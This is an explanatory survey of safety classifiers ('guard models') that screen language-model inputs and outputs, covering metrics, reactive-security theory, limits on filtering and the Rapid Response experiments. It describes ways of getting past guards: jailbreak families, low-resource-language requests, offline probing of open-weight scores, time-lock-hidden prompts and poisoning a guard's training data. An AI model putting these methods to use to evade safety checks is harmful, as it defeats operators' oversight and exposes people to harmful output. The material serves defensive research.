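# Static and Reactive Safety Classifiers for Language Models, and the Exposure of Open and Proprietary Guard Models

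## Guard models, and what static, reactive, open and proprietary mean

A guard model is a classifier that screens the text going into and coming out of a large language model and labels each piece safe or unsafe. It is separate from the model that answers users, and usually much smaller. Companies run guards because the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests does not hold against every jailbreak, meaning an input written to make a model produce content it should refuse. Retraining the main model after each new jailbreak costs a great deal. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, give this as a reason why production systems increasingly put a compact guard, of roughly 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, beside a far larger model. (Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts.)

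Guard models differ in two ways that affect how well they hold up against people trying to get past them. A static guard stays as it was on the day of release, while operators change a reactive guard in response to attacks. Anyone can download an open guard, while a proprietary guard is available only through a company's service. Guards exist in all four combinations, including open guards that are reactive and proprietary guards that are static.

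### From text to verdict

*RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a guard that reasons before it answers, describes how guard models are usually used. The guard first checks the user's prompt against a set of safety policies. If it finds a violation, the system blocks the prompt; if not, the main model writes a response. The guard then checks the prompt and response together, and the system either blocks the response or shows it to the user. In the paper's notation, the guard is a function, y = G(S, x), where S is the set of policies, x is a prompt or a prompt–response pair, and y is "safe" or "unsafe".

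Not every product screens both prompts and outputs. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, explains that blocking a prompt early saves the cost of running the main model, while checking the output catches harmful answers to innocent-looking prompts. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the documentation for one of the best-known guards, adds that output screening lets the main model try to answer a dubious prompt safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, input screening cut safety violations more than output screening did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate more.

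The policies are usually lists of harm categories. Llama Guard 4 has fourteen categories, from violent crimes to the abuse of code-running tools, and most of them follow a taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons. When Meta's sample program submits a question about making a bomb, the model outputs "unsafe" and the code S9, which stands for indiscriminate weapons.

Behind the word there is often a number. Many guards are themselves language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time after computing a raw score, or logit, for every possible token. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, take the logits of "safe" and "unsafe" for the first token of the answer and turn them into a probability:

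$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

The verdict is "unsafe" whenever this score reaches a threshold, τ, that the operator sets. If the logit for "unsafe" is higher by 1, the score is about 0.73, so a threshold of 0.5 blocks the text and a threshold of 0.8 lets it through. Lowering τ catches more borderline harm but also blocks more innocent text. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes a similar first-token score for an earlier guard in Meta's series.

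Newer guards compute the score in the same way but let the operator define what is scored. *Introducing Shieldstral* (Mistral AI, August 2026) announced the release of a guard that takes a yes-or-no question in plain language, such as whether a text promotes physical violence, and computes its score from the logits of "yes" and "no". *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, October 2026) introduced PolicyLM-1.7B, which takes a written policy and returns scores between 0 and 1 for several categories at once. Other guards have no adjustable threshold. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a middle label, "controversial", and the operator chooses whether to treat everything under it as safe or unsafe.

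### Counting the mistakes

A guard can miss unsafe text or flag safe text, and how much each error matters depends on how common unsafe text is. ToxicChat is a public test set of real prompts to a chatbot demo, and about 7% of them are toxic. The example below applies a hypothetical guard to 1,000 prompts with the same share of toxic prompts.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 56 | 14 | 70 |
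| Safe prompts | 28 | 902 | 930 |
| Total | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags, here 56 of 70, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of safe items that it flags, here 28 of 930, or about 3%. Some evaluators instead report specificity, the share of safe items that pass, which is 97% here. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, here 56 of 84, or 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.73 here.

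Precision is low here, even though the guard wrongly flags only 3% of safe prompts, because safe prompts far outnumber unsafe ones. On a test set of 500 unsafe and 500 safe prompts, the same guard would still flag 80% of the unsafe prompts (400) and 3% of the safe ones (15). Precision would rise to 96% and F1 to 0.87, though the guard would be no better than before. An F1 score from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how many of the alarms in a live service will be false.

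Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain harmful output despite the defence. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and test of jailbreak defences, counts an attack as successful only when the guard lets the exchange through and the main model produces the harmful content. If all 70 unsafe prompts in the table were attacks, and the main model refused 9 of the 14 that got past the guard, the rate would be 5 in 70, about 7%.

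So the figure describes a guard and a main model together, and it can make the guard look more effective than it is. In one test by Wang and colleagues, the original Llama Guard, screening inputs, let through 95% of a set of harmful prompts in Bengali. Only 4.4% of the prompts succeeded, but the same share had succeeded without a guard. They therefore also report the share of attacks that get past the guard alone.

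### What changes after release

A static guard's weights, rules and stored examples do not change in response to attacks seen after release. A reactive guard is one that people or an automatic process change in response to attacks observed in use. Ming and colleagues' survey of earlier work suggests a scale from no change to regular retraining.

Guards at the bottom of the scale do not change. Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 are examples when run as downloaded, and Ming and colleagues describe this as the most common state of guards in service.

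Some guards keep their weights fixed but update the rules or prompts around them, as ShieldLearner (2025) does. Ming and colleagues object that an attack in a new form won't match any of the existing rules. Other guards store past attacks and retrieve those similar to each new input. Membrane and SafeHarbor, two 2026 systems for protecting AI agents, do this. An attack has to be encountered before it can be stored, and Ming and colleagues add that stored attacks help little against variants. They made these criticisms of rules and memory while presenting a rival system, and they gave no measurements to support them.

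More reactive systems change the guard's weights, and they differ in what triggers the retraining. AdaptiveGuard, a research system from 2025, uses an anomaly detector to find out-of-distribution inputs, meaning those unlike the classifier's training data. It treats these inputs as possible jailbreaks and updates the guard. The detector may miss harmful content written in ordinary-looking prose. The Chinese security company Sangfor retrains its guard from failures found in live customer traffic, after staff have confirmed each one.

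All retraining of this kind follows an update loop of noticing a missed attack, confirming it, producing training data, retraining, testing and redeploying. Adaptation time is the time, in hours or days, from confirming a new threat to having an updated guard ready to deploy. It excludes the time the attack went unnoticed, which could be most of the delay for an attack that is hard to detect.

In anticipatory training, developers generate attacks themselves and train the guard on them before anyone has used them. Even after extensive anticipatory training, a guard is static if it is never updated again. Synthetic data does not by itself make a guard anticipatory. If a team takes a few dozen attacks from its logs, has language models write thousands of variants and retrains the guard on those, the guard is reactive because the process began with observed attacks.

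In practice, a reactive system can include anticipatory training. Sangfor's staff learn of new jailbreak techniques from customers, research preprints, security forums and internal red-team exercises, in which employees play the attacker. If the red team invents a technique and the company trains against it before any outsider tries it, that round of training is anticipatory.

The terms used in the literature don't indicate whether anyone changes a guard after an attack. Wang and colleagues also sort defences into static and dynamic, but they call a defence dynamic if it alters the user's input, for instance by scrambling some characters. Such a defence can go years without an update. Zheng and colleagues call their guard adaptive because users can give it new policies.

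### Open-weight and proprietary

An open-weight guard is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not the training data are public. A proprietary guard is one that outsiders can reach only through its owner's service. Licences vary among open-weight guards. Mistral AI released Shieldstral under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while Meta asks people to fill in a form and accept its own terms before they download Llama Guard 4.

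A guard that anyone can download is open-weight, not proprietary, even if its vendor also hosts it. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), published in October, offers one guard both as a download and through a hosted service. CoPE-B-S1 is open-weight because anyone can study it on their own machine, however a given customer runs it. Whether the base model is open matters less. Sangfor built its guard on Qwen3-1.7B, which anyone can download, but the fine-tuned guard is a commercial product, and Ming and colleagues released only a collection of test sets from the project.

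| | Open-weight | Proprietary |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI's Moderation API |
| Reactive | AdaptiveGuard | Sangfor's guard, OpenAI's Safety Reasoner |

The static open-weight category has the most models. It includes Qwen3Guard, released in September 2025 (Qwen, 2025), and most of the guards that Artificial Analysis compared. The Moderation API, a hosted service that checks text and images, is proprietary, and Wang and Li describe its models as static.

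Safety Reasoner is a guard that OpenAI uses inside its own products. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company can change the guard's policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI often launches a new model under strict policies and adjusts those policies as it learns more about the risks. Rewriting the rules in this way is probably only partly reactive, since relaxing a policy that proved too strict is not a response to an attack.

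The reactive open-weight category has the fewest examples. AdaptiveGuard belongs there because other researchers can run and retrain it, as Ming and colleagues did for a comparison, but it is a research system. A plausible reason for the shortage is that keeping a reactive guard open means publishing each update, to attackers as well as to everyone else. An operator can download an open guard and retrain it on every attack it misses, but unless the operator publishes the new weights, outsiders can't access them and the guard has become proprietary.

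### Hard cases

Some guards take their policy as an input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in two sizes, takes the operator's written policy and the text to judge, then generates a chain of reasoning followed by a verdict. Its weights are open and fixed, but the guard is static only if the operator also leaves the policy unchanged. If the operator rewrites the policy each time an attack gets through, the guard is reactive. The terms "static" and "reactive" must therefore describe the guard as deployed, including its policy, threshold and any stored examples.

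Developers may also change a guard's policy without reacting to an attack. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI published a set of policies, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, to help developers protect teenagers. Adopting them widens what the guard looks for and changes its verdicts, while its weights stay the same. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so for some harms retraining remains a better repair than rewriting the policy.

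The Llama Guard series is best read as a series of static guards. Meta has released successive versions at uneven intervals, up to Llama Guard 4, whose release NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025) dates to April 29, 2025. Each version is frozen. Meta does invite people to report vulnerabilities and promises to look into improvements for future versions, which resembles a very slow update loop. But the new training data it describes for version 4, multilingual text and sets of images, extend the guard to more kinds of input, and Meta does not present them as a response to attacks. A new release also leaves copies already in use unchanged, so anyone running Llama Guard 3 has the same weights after April 2025 as before, until they choose to replace them.

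It is hard to tell whether a hosted guard model is static, because the owner can swap the model behind an unchanged web address without telling anyone, and customers would notice only if they kept re-running the same tests. Wang and Li call the Moderation API static, but they are describing it from outside. OpenAI says that changing the policy of such a classifier requires retraining it, which rules out quick edits to a written policy but leaves open how often the company retrains. If the owner of a proprietary guard publishes no record of changes, whether the guard is static should be recorded as "unknown", and any test result needs a date. With an open-weight guard, a tester can check that today's file is identical to last year's.

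Some guards combine open software with a closed model. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit for adding safety checks to a chatbot, and an operator can set it up so that OpenAI's GPT-4o classifies the prompts and responses. Anyone can read the toolkit's code, but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the model's weights. Such a guard is proprietary because its classifier is closed. It can also change when OpenAI changes the model, with no edit to the toolkit.

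Wrappers still affect what an operator gets. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *llama guard*, a wrapper for Meta's guards returns a verdict and categories but no score. The operator therefore can't set a threshold, although the model computes a probability for its first token every time. An attacker who downloads the same weights can read that probability directly.

### Exposure and coverage

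Exposure is how much an attacker can see of a guard and how freely they can test inputs against it. It is highest for an open-weight guard running with its default settings, because an attacker can inspect the weights, read exact scores and try any number of inputs on a private machine without the operator knowing. A hosted service hides the weights but may still return scores. A guard built into a chatbot reveals less, perhaps only that no reply arrived, and the company can log the attempts and close the account.

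Whether a guard is open or proprietary therefore gives only a rough idea of how exposed it is. An operator of gpt-oss-safeguard can keep its policy private and doesn't have to disclose which guard it runs. A proprietary guard with a cheap, unmetered interface lets attackers experiment extensively.

Coverage is the range of harms, domains, languages and formats in which a guard catches unsafe content. Developers usually state it as a list. NVIDIA, for example, lists 23 harm categories and nine languages for its guard *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*. Ordinary requests can fall outside a guard's coverage, even when the user has not disguised them or attempted a jailbreak. Zheng and colleagues give the example of someone asking how to download Netflix shows without paying, which a guard passes as safe if its training never included intellectual property violations. A guard may also perform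 unevenly across the items on its list. Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 has a recall of 69% in English and 43% across seven other languages it supports.

A guard can do well on exposure and badly on coverage. OpenAI keeps the weights of its Moderation API secret, but Wang and Li call the API highly reliable in English and limited in low-resource languages, those with little text available for training. They make a competing product, so they have an interest in that judgement. Someone who writes a harmful request in a language the guard handles poorly may get it through without knowing anything about the guard, and secret weights don't prevent that. Wang and Li's own guard is more exposed because anyone can download it, but they state that it supports 119 languages and dialects.

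## Theory: when learning from attacks matches a fixed defence

A reactive guard improves only after someone has attacked it. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, modelled a defender who begins with no knowledge and learns only from past attacks. They proved that this defender does almost as well, in the long run, as the best defence anyone could have fixed in advance. Their result challenges the view of many security professionals, who consider reactive defence weaker and advise companies to find their weaknesses before attackers do. The model describes company networks, and guard models meet its conditions only in part.

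### The model

The system is a graph of states joined by arrows, called edges. A state might be "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step that takes the attacker from one state to another. An attack is a path of edges from a fixed starting state. The attacker collects a reward at each state along the path, and the payoff is the sum of these rewards.

The defender has a budget B and divides it among the edges, putting an amount d(e) on edge e. Each edge also has an attack surface, w(e), which measures how hard it is to defend. Barth and colleagues compare defending an edge to walling off a hallway: the wider the hallway, the more bricks it takes to reach a given height. An attack a then costs the attacker

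$$\text{cost}(a, d) = \sum_{e \in a} \frac{d(e)}{w(e)}$$

and the attacker's profit is the payoff minus this cost. Defence in this model never blocks an attack outright. It only makes the attack more expensive, in the hope that the attacker will eventually find something better to do.

One of the paper's examples is a data centre in which the attacker must go through a front-end server (reward 1, attack surface 1) to reach a database (reward 9, attack surface 1/9). If the defender splits a budget of 2 evenly, taking the front end costs the attacker 1 and earns 1, while taking both costs 10 and earns 10, so the attacker breaks even either way. If the defender puts the whole budget on the database, the attacker can take the front end at no cost. Putting it all on the front end lets the attacker take both for a cost of 2 and earn 10.

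The game runs for T rounds. In each round the defender sets the allocation, the attacker sees it and chooses a path, and the defender then learns which edges the attacker used and the size of each one's attack surface. The defender never sees the rewards and doesn't know that an edge exists until the attacker uses it. The results hold for any sequence of attacks, so the attacker need not be rational.

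### The update rule

The defender starts with no known edges and so defends nothing in the first round. After each attack, the defender takes four steps:

1. Add any newly revealed edges to the list of known edges.
2. For each edge on the attack path, add 1/w(e) to that edge's running tally, n(e).
3. Give every known edge a weight of (1/β)ⁿ⁽ᵉ⁾, where β is a number between 0 and 1.
4. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights. The result is the share of the budget that the edge gets in the next round.

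Because the tally is an exponent, each attack on an edge multiplies its weight. Suppose the defender knows two edges, both with an attack surface of 1, and attackers have used one three times and the other once. With β at 0.5, the weights are 8 and 2, so the edges get 80% and 20% of the budget. With β at 0.9 the split is about 55 to 45, and with β at 0.1 it is 99 to 1. A smaller β therefore makes the defender move budget towards attacked edges more aggressively.

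Barth and colleagues set it by the formula

$$\beta_t = \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{2 \log |E_t| / (t+1)}}$$

where |E_t| is the number of edges known after t attacks and the logarithm is natural. With ten known edges, β is about 0.82 after 100 attacks and 0.98 after 10,000. As the record grows, a single new attack moves the budget less, which keeps the defender from overreacting to the latest incident.

### The price of waiting

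The main theorem compares this defender with the best fixed allocation, chosen by someone who knows the whole graph. It replays the same attacks against both and bounds the difference in the attacker's average profit:

$$\text{average excess profit} \le B\sqrt{\frac{\log |E|}{2T}} + \frac{B\left(\log |E| + \overline{1/w}\right)}{T}$$

Here |E| is the number of edges in the whole graph, and the last symbol in the bracket is the mean of 1/w over all of them. That mean appears in the bound because the defender does not know the edges in advance. It is small because each edge is new to the defender only once, and a defender who knew the graph but not the attacker would have started with only B/|E| on that edge. The proof also requires every attack surface to be at least 1. Changing the unit of budget can ensure this, but it increases B and therefore the bound.

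The table gives the bound for a budget of 1 and attack surfaces that all equal 1.

| Attacks so far | 10 edges | 1,000 edges |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.140 | 0.265 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.019 |

Multiplying the number of edges by 100 less than doubles the bound, because the bound depends on the number of edges only through its logarithm. Whether 0.14 is a small loss depends on the attacks. If all 100 attacks use the same single edge, the best fixed defence charges the attacker 1 each time, so the reactive defender is sure to charge at least 0.86 on average. If the attacks are single steps spread evenly over ten edges, even the best fixed defence charges only 0.1 per attack, and a defender who charged nothing would still come within 0.14 of that. In this case the guarantee becomes informative only after about 175 attacks, when the bound falls below 0.1.

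Barth and colleagues prove a similar result for return on attack, the payoff divided by the cost, but it requires many more attacks. For ten edges that all leave the starting point, their formula gives about 78,000 attacks to guarantee that the attacker's return is within a factor of two of its return against the best fixed defence, and about 2.4 million to guarantee that it is within 10%. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so a defender may converge much sooner.

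No other reactive rule could do much better in the worst case. Suppose two edges lead to the same prize and the attacker tosses a coin each round to choose between them. Past attacks then don't help predict the next one, and any reactive defender with a budget of 1 imposes an average cost of 1/2 per round on the attacker. But one edge will be attacked more often by chance, and a fixed defender with hindsight would put the whole budget on that edge. Over T rounds, the fixed defender gains an advantage proportional to √T, so the average gap per round shrinks no faster than 1/√T.

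The attacker's payoffs are the same against the reactive defence and the best fixed one, so they cancel out in the comparison, leaving only the difference in costs. If attacks pay well against the best fixed defence, they also pay well against the reactive one, so the theorem doesn't show that the attacks fail or that the attacker loses money.

### When the defender misjudges the attacker

Reactive defence can also beat a fixed defence if the fixed defender doesn't know what the attacker wants. In one example from Barth and colleagues, eight edges, each with an attack surface of 1, lead from the starting point to eight separate targets. One target is worth 8 to the attacker and the others are worth nothing.

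A fixed defender who can't tell the targets apart has little choice but to put an eighth of the budget on each edge. With a budget of 1, the attacker pays 1/8 for a reward of 8, a return of 64. A defender who knew the valuable target would put the whole budget on that edge and hold the return to 8. Not knowing the target therefore multiplies the attacker's return by eight, the number of targets, and with 100 targets the factor would be 100. The first attack on the reactive defender costs the attacker nothing, but the defender then moves the whole budget to the edge the attacker used. Over 100 attacks on the valuable target, the attacker pays a total of 99 against the reactive defender, 12.5 against the uninformed fixed defender and 100 against the informed one.

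A fixed defender can also mistake the attacker's motive. In another example, a satellite office is worth 1, headquarters is worth 10 and the defence budget is 9. Against an attacker who wants profit, the best fixed defence puts all 9 on headquarters, which leaves the attacker a profit of 1 at either place. An attacker who wants the highest return on attack will instead choose the undefended satellite office, which costs nothing to attack. A reactive defender uses the same rule against both attackers.

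These examples matter for guard models because the developers of real static guards, unlike the fixed defender in the theorem, don't know every family of jailbreak that will appear or which ones attackers will prefer. They resemble the uninformed defender in the star, so a reactive defence that only just matches the best fixed defence could beat an actual static guard by a wide margin. Barth and colleagues add that their results stay qualitatively the same if the fixed defender can reallocate the budget a set number of times, which is closer to a series of releases such as Llama Guard.

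### Attackers who respond to the defence

Replaying the same attacks against both defences favours the fixed one, because attackers who could choose would have looked for its weaknesses. In later work on security games, the defender commits to a randomised plan, such as a patrol schedule, and attackers study it before choosing their targets. Success is usually measured by regret, the difference between the learner's total result and that of the best fixed plan. If regret over T rounds grows as √T, the average difference per round shrinks towards zero, as it does in Barth and colleagues' bound.

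The strongest recent result of this kind is in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In their model, an adversary may change the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one hits from round to round. The defender still achieves regret of order √T, even when it observes only one aggregate outcome per round and doesn't learn who attacked or how intensely. Chen and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this order in their model. They report that the 2015 method of Balcan and colleagues had regret of order T^(2/3) under partial feedback, with only one attacker per round.

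This defender needs less feedback than Barth and colleagues' defender but more prior knowledge. It knows the full list of targets and the value each type of attacker places on them. Such a list would not include a new family of jailbreaks. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) is closer to guard models in one respect, because its defender chooses how likely a classifier is to detect each kind of input rather than how to divide a budget. That defender can also learn online with low regret, again against attackers who respond to the detection probabilities in use.

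### Attacks that nobody notices

Barth and colleagues name two conditions for their result: no single attack is catastrophic, and the defender can move the budget without penalty. They also assume that the defender observes the attacks. Applying these conditions to guard models is only an analogy. An edge might represent a family of jailbreaks, the budget might represent training effort and the guard's limited capacity, and the attacker's cost might represent the work of finding a prompt that gets through.

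Observation is probably the condition that guards fail most often. A company can find traces of a break-in in its logs, but a successful jailbreak may look like any other exchange that the guard passed. Users can report spam that gets past a filter, but someone who tricks a chatbot into giving a harmful answer has no reason to report it.

Learning theorists call this kind of one-sided feedback "apple tasting", because the learner finds out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) analyses a classifier that receives the correct label only when it answers "1". A guard fits this description if "1" means "unsafe" and staff review everything it flags and nothing it passes. Suppose that exactly one of infinitely many possible inputs is unsafe. With full feedback, the guard can pass everything until it misses that input, then flag it every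 time afterwards, making one error in total. Without feedback on what it passes, it could miss the input every time and never be corrected. To learn, it must sometimes flag inputs without any evidence that they are unsafe. The lowest achievable expected number of mistakes then grows as √T, where T is the number of inputs it classifies. That is on the order of 100 mistakes for 10,000 inputs and 1,000 for a million.

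So one-sided feedback slows learning without preventing it, provided the learner keeps checking. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) shows that it helps to check at random. If even the best available rule makes about √T mistakes over T inputs, a randomised learner in the harder cases also makes about √T, up to logarithmic factors, while a learner without randomness makes about T^(3/4). For a million inputs, that is roughly 1,000 mistakes against 32,000. The practical counterpart is for staff to review a random sample of the traffic the guard has passed, which takes time but doesn't block anyone.

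An attacker may also plant decoys to mislead the defender. The bound covers decoys that are real attacks on worthless targets, because it holds for any sequence of attacks and the attacker spends resources on each one. But the model assumes that everything the defender records as an attack really was one, and an attacker could try to taint a guard's training data with harmless text that looks like an attack. The model also leaves out innocent users. Over-defending an edge in a company network wastes budget, whereas a guard that overreacts starts refusing ordinary requests.

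### Retraining has a price

In Barth and colleagues' model, the defender changes the allocation after every attack, at no cost. Their example is a manager who moves staff from firewalls to database security, which they consider fairly cheap. Each update to a guard takes work, so an operator will usually wait and handle attacks in batches.

Research on "bandits" shows when that matters. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the loss from that option. With a fixed number of options, the learner can still keep regret to order √T if feedback is limited but there are no switching costs, or if there are switching costs but it sees the losses of all the options. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) showed that limited feedback and switching costs together raise the best achievable regret to about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds,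 ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a regret of 10,000 instead of 1,000.

The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing the loss from switching against the regret from poor choices. Suppose the learner may switch only once every b rounds, and each switch adds 1 to its loss. Over T rounds, switching adds at most T/b. The learner also makes only T/b separate decisions, each affecting its loss by up to b, so its regret from poor choices is about b√(T/b), or √(Tb). The two terms are equal when b is about T^(1/3), and each is then about T^(2/3). *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) proves that simple batching is not quite the best method, but the improvement is only a logarithmic factor.

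Guard operators should therefore consider monitoring and retraining costs together. An operator who sees nearly every attack can retrain slowly without losing the √T rate. The worst position is to see few attacks and also find retraining expensive. The bandit results apply to losses fixed in advance, but people writing jailbreaks adapt to the guard, so actual performance may be worse.

### When one failure is enough

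Barth and colleagues concede that reactive defence suits catastrophic attacks badly, because there is no "next round" in which to use the lesson. Their example of a tolerable attack is the theft of credit card numbers, which is regrettable but doesn't end the business. Some guard failures are also tolerable. One insulting reply does limited harm, and the number that get through over a month matters more. But a person who obtains working instructions for a weapon needs to succeed only once and can copy the answer, so the operator gets no second attempt to learn from.

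The essay *low stakes alignment*, which is about training AI systems in general, makes the condition precise. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. The essay's target is a total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, of order

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

where ρ is the most that a single decision can cost and k is the delay, in decisions, before the system has learned from new data. For a guard, k would include both the adaptation time and the time that an attack goes unnoticed. Halving the delay halves the bound. But if ρ is enormous, no realistic delay makes the bound useful. The argument is heuristic for neural networks, since the standard proof requires a simpler kind of training problem. The researchers behind *Rapid Response*, a 2024 paper on updating guards from a handful of observed jailbreaks,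 also treat low stakes as a condition for their approach.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study what happens without that condition. They score a learner by its chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe, which is the product of the chances in each round. A system that is safe 99.9% of the time has a high average safety score, but its chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is about 1 in 22,000. The learner can ask a mentor what to do, but they prove that, in general, it must either keep asking at a constant rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

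They also give conditions under which the learner can ask the mentor for help less and less often while its total risk approaches the mentor's. The mentor's behaviour must be learnable in the ordinary sense, and an action the mentor chose for one input must be nearly as good for similar inputs. A guard could ask for help by holding unfamiliar requests for a human reviewer. The similarity condition looks harder to meet, because people who write jailbreaks try to make harmful requests resemble harmless ones.

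This supports using different methods for different harms. Learning from observed attacks is sound for abuse that does damage through volume. For harms where one successful attack is enough, the theory doesn't justify waiting for one, and protection has to come from anticipatory training, human review or limits on what the main model can do.

### Limits on any filter

The results on learning assume that the defender can counter an attack once it is known, but this assumption can fail. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter for some language models can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

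The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message and are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. If a filter has to run much faster than the main model, only the main model has time to recover a request hidden this way. Reactive training wouldn't help, because such prompts are quick to produce. A developer could already train a filter on as many as they liked, and the theorem covers filters trained in this way.

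Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the language model in their proof is contrived, since it has to look for hidden messages and act on them. But they point out that attackers have often exploited weaknesses that cryptographers once thought artificial, including one behind a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a small, fast guard can protect every model, but it doesn't estimate how often real guards fail. Still, the gap in computing power it depends on is normal between a guard and the model it protects.

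Ball and colleagues also construct cases in which an output filter can't recognise harmful answers, even with more computing power than the main model. The harm in these cases must be hard to see in the text itself, as in their example of a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) looked for such a limit in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They tested several kinds of filter on a range of language models, giving the filters increasing query budgets. Harmful output fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and every kind of filter. This is weak evidence of a real limit, because they identified harm by keywords. If keyword matching wrongly counts even a few safe answers as harmful, the measured rate will level off above zero however good the filter is.

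## Experiments: guards that learn from observed or generated attacks

In Barth and colleagues' model, an attack on one edge gives the defender no reason to protect a similar edge. A guard that learned this way would be of little use, because people who write jailbreaks can reword them endlessly. A guard's practical value depends on how well it blocks new variants after learning from a few examples. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, November 2024) began this line of experiments by giving a guard a single example of each kind of attack. Other researchers have since tried to detect new attacks automatically, to store attacks instead of retraining on them, and to train guards against simulated attackers that keep changing.

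### One example of each attack

Attackers had publicly broken some of the best new defences within hours of release, and a decade of work on defending image classifiers against similar attacks had made little progress. Peng and colleagues proposed putting less effort into a guard that resists every attack and more into blocking each new attack soon after it appears.

The benchmark, RapidResponseBench, covers six families of attack. In one family, a program rewrites a prompt until it works. In others, the attacker hides the request inside an unrelated task, encodes it, or works up to it over a long conversation. Each family has three sets of prompts: examples for the defender to learn from, a test set of attacks in the same form, and a test set of attacks in an altered form. Each set covers 100 harmful requests, and no request appears in more than one set, so a guard can't do well by memorising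 topics.

The attacks target GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each with Llama Guard 2 screening its inputs. To measure the effect on ordinary users, Peng and colleagues count refusals on WildChat, a collection of real questions to ChatGPT with the inappropriate ones filtered out.

A handful of attacks is too few to retrain the guard on, so a second language model generates more. It reads an observed attack, summarises how it works and writes similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per attack family. The guard is still reactive, because the second model imitates observed attacks and doesn't search for new kinds.

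Fine-tuning the guard on examples multiplied from one attack per family cut attack success by 99.6% on the known forms and by 93.6% on the variants, averaged over the three models. These cuts are relative, so if 5,000 attempts of each kind had succeeded before, about 20 of the known forms and 320 of the variants would still succeed. Even one example per family therefore taught the guard a good deal about attacks it had not seen.

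### Five uses of the same examples

Fine-tuning was one of five defences that Peng and colleagues compared. All five used the same multiplied examples.

| Defence | What it does with the examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | A language model writes text patterns that match the attacks but spare harmless prompts | Attack success fell more than 15-fold on known forms after one example, but the patterns worked much less well on variants |
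| Fine-tuning | Llama Guard 2 trains on the attacks and on harmless prompts | Best on both known forms and variants |
| Embeddings | A simple classifier learns from numerical summaries of the prompts | Lost much of its effect on variants |
| Retrieved examples | The five stored attacks most similar to each new prompt go into the guard's own prompt | Held up better on variants than patterns or embeddings |
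| Defensive suffix | A language model writes a text that the system adds to every user's prompt | Sometimes did better on variants than on known forms, but gained little from extra examples |

A regular expression can match one form of an attack almost perfectly but fail on a variant. Testing only on known forms would therefore have made the regular expressions look nearly as good as fine-tuning.

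Most of the benefit of fine-tuning came from generating extra examples of the observed attacks. Attacks on the fine-tuned guard, counting known forms and variants together, succeeded 12% of the time without the extra examples and about 1.3% of the time with 1,000 attempts to generate examples per attack family. For the version without extra examples, Peng and colleagues repeated the observed attack until the dataset was equally large, so the gain came from variety rather than longer training. The quality of the model that generated the examples mattered less. Replacing the weakest model, with 8 billion parameters, with the strongest, with 405 billion, lowered attack success by about 40%, and results didn't improve steadily with size for the models in between.

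A success rate of 1.3% is low for one attempt but not for a persistent attacker. If each attempt independently had a 1.3% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. A guard that blocks one prompt will probably block a close copy, but an attacker can also learn from each failure.

All five defences increased refusals on WildChat, and fine-tuning increased them least. This was partly because Peng and colleagues reset the guard's threshold after training to keep its refusal rate at its earlier level, and partly because they included harmless WildChat prompts in the training data. The false-alarm test therefore used the same kind of text as the training, which they acknowledge explains part of the result.

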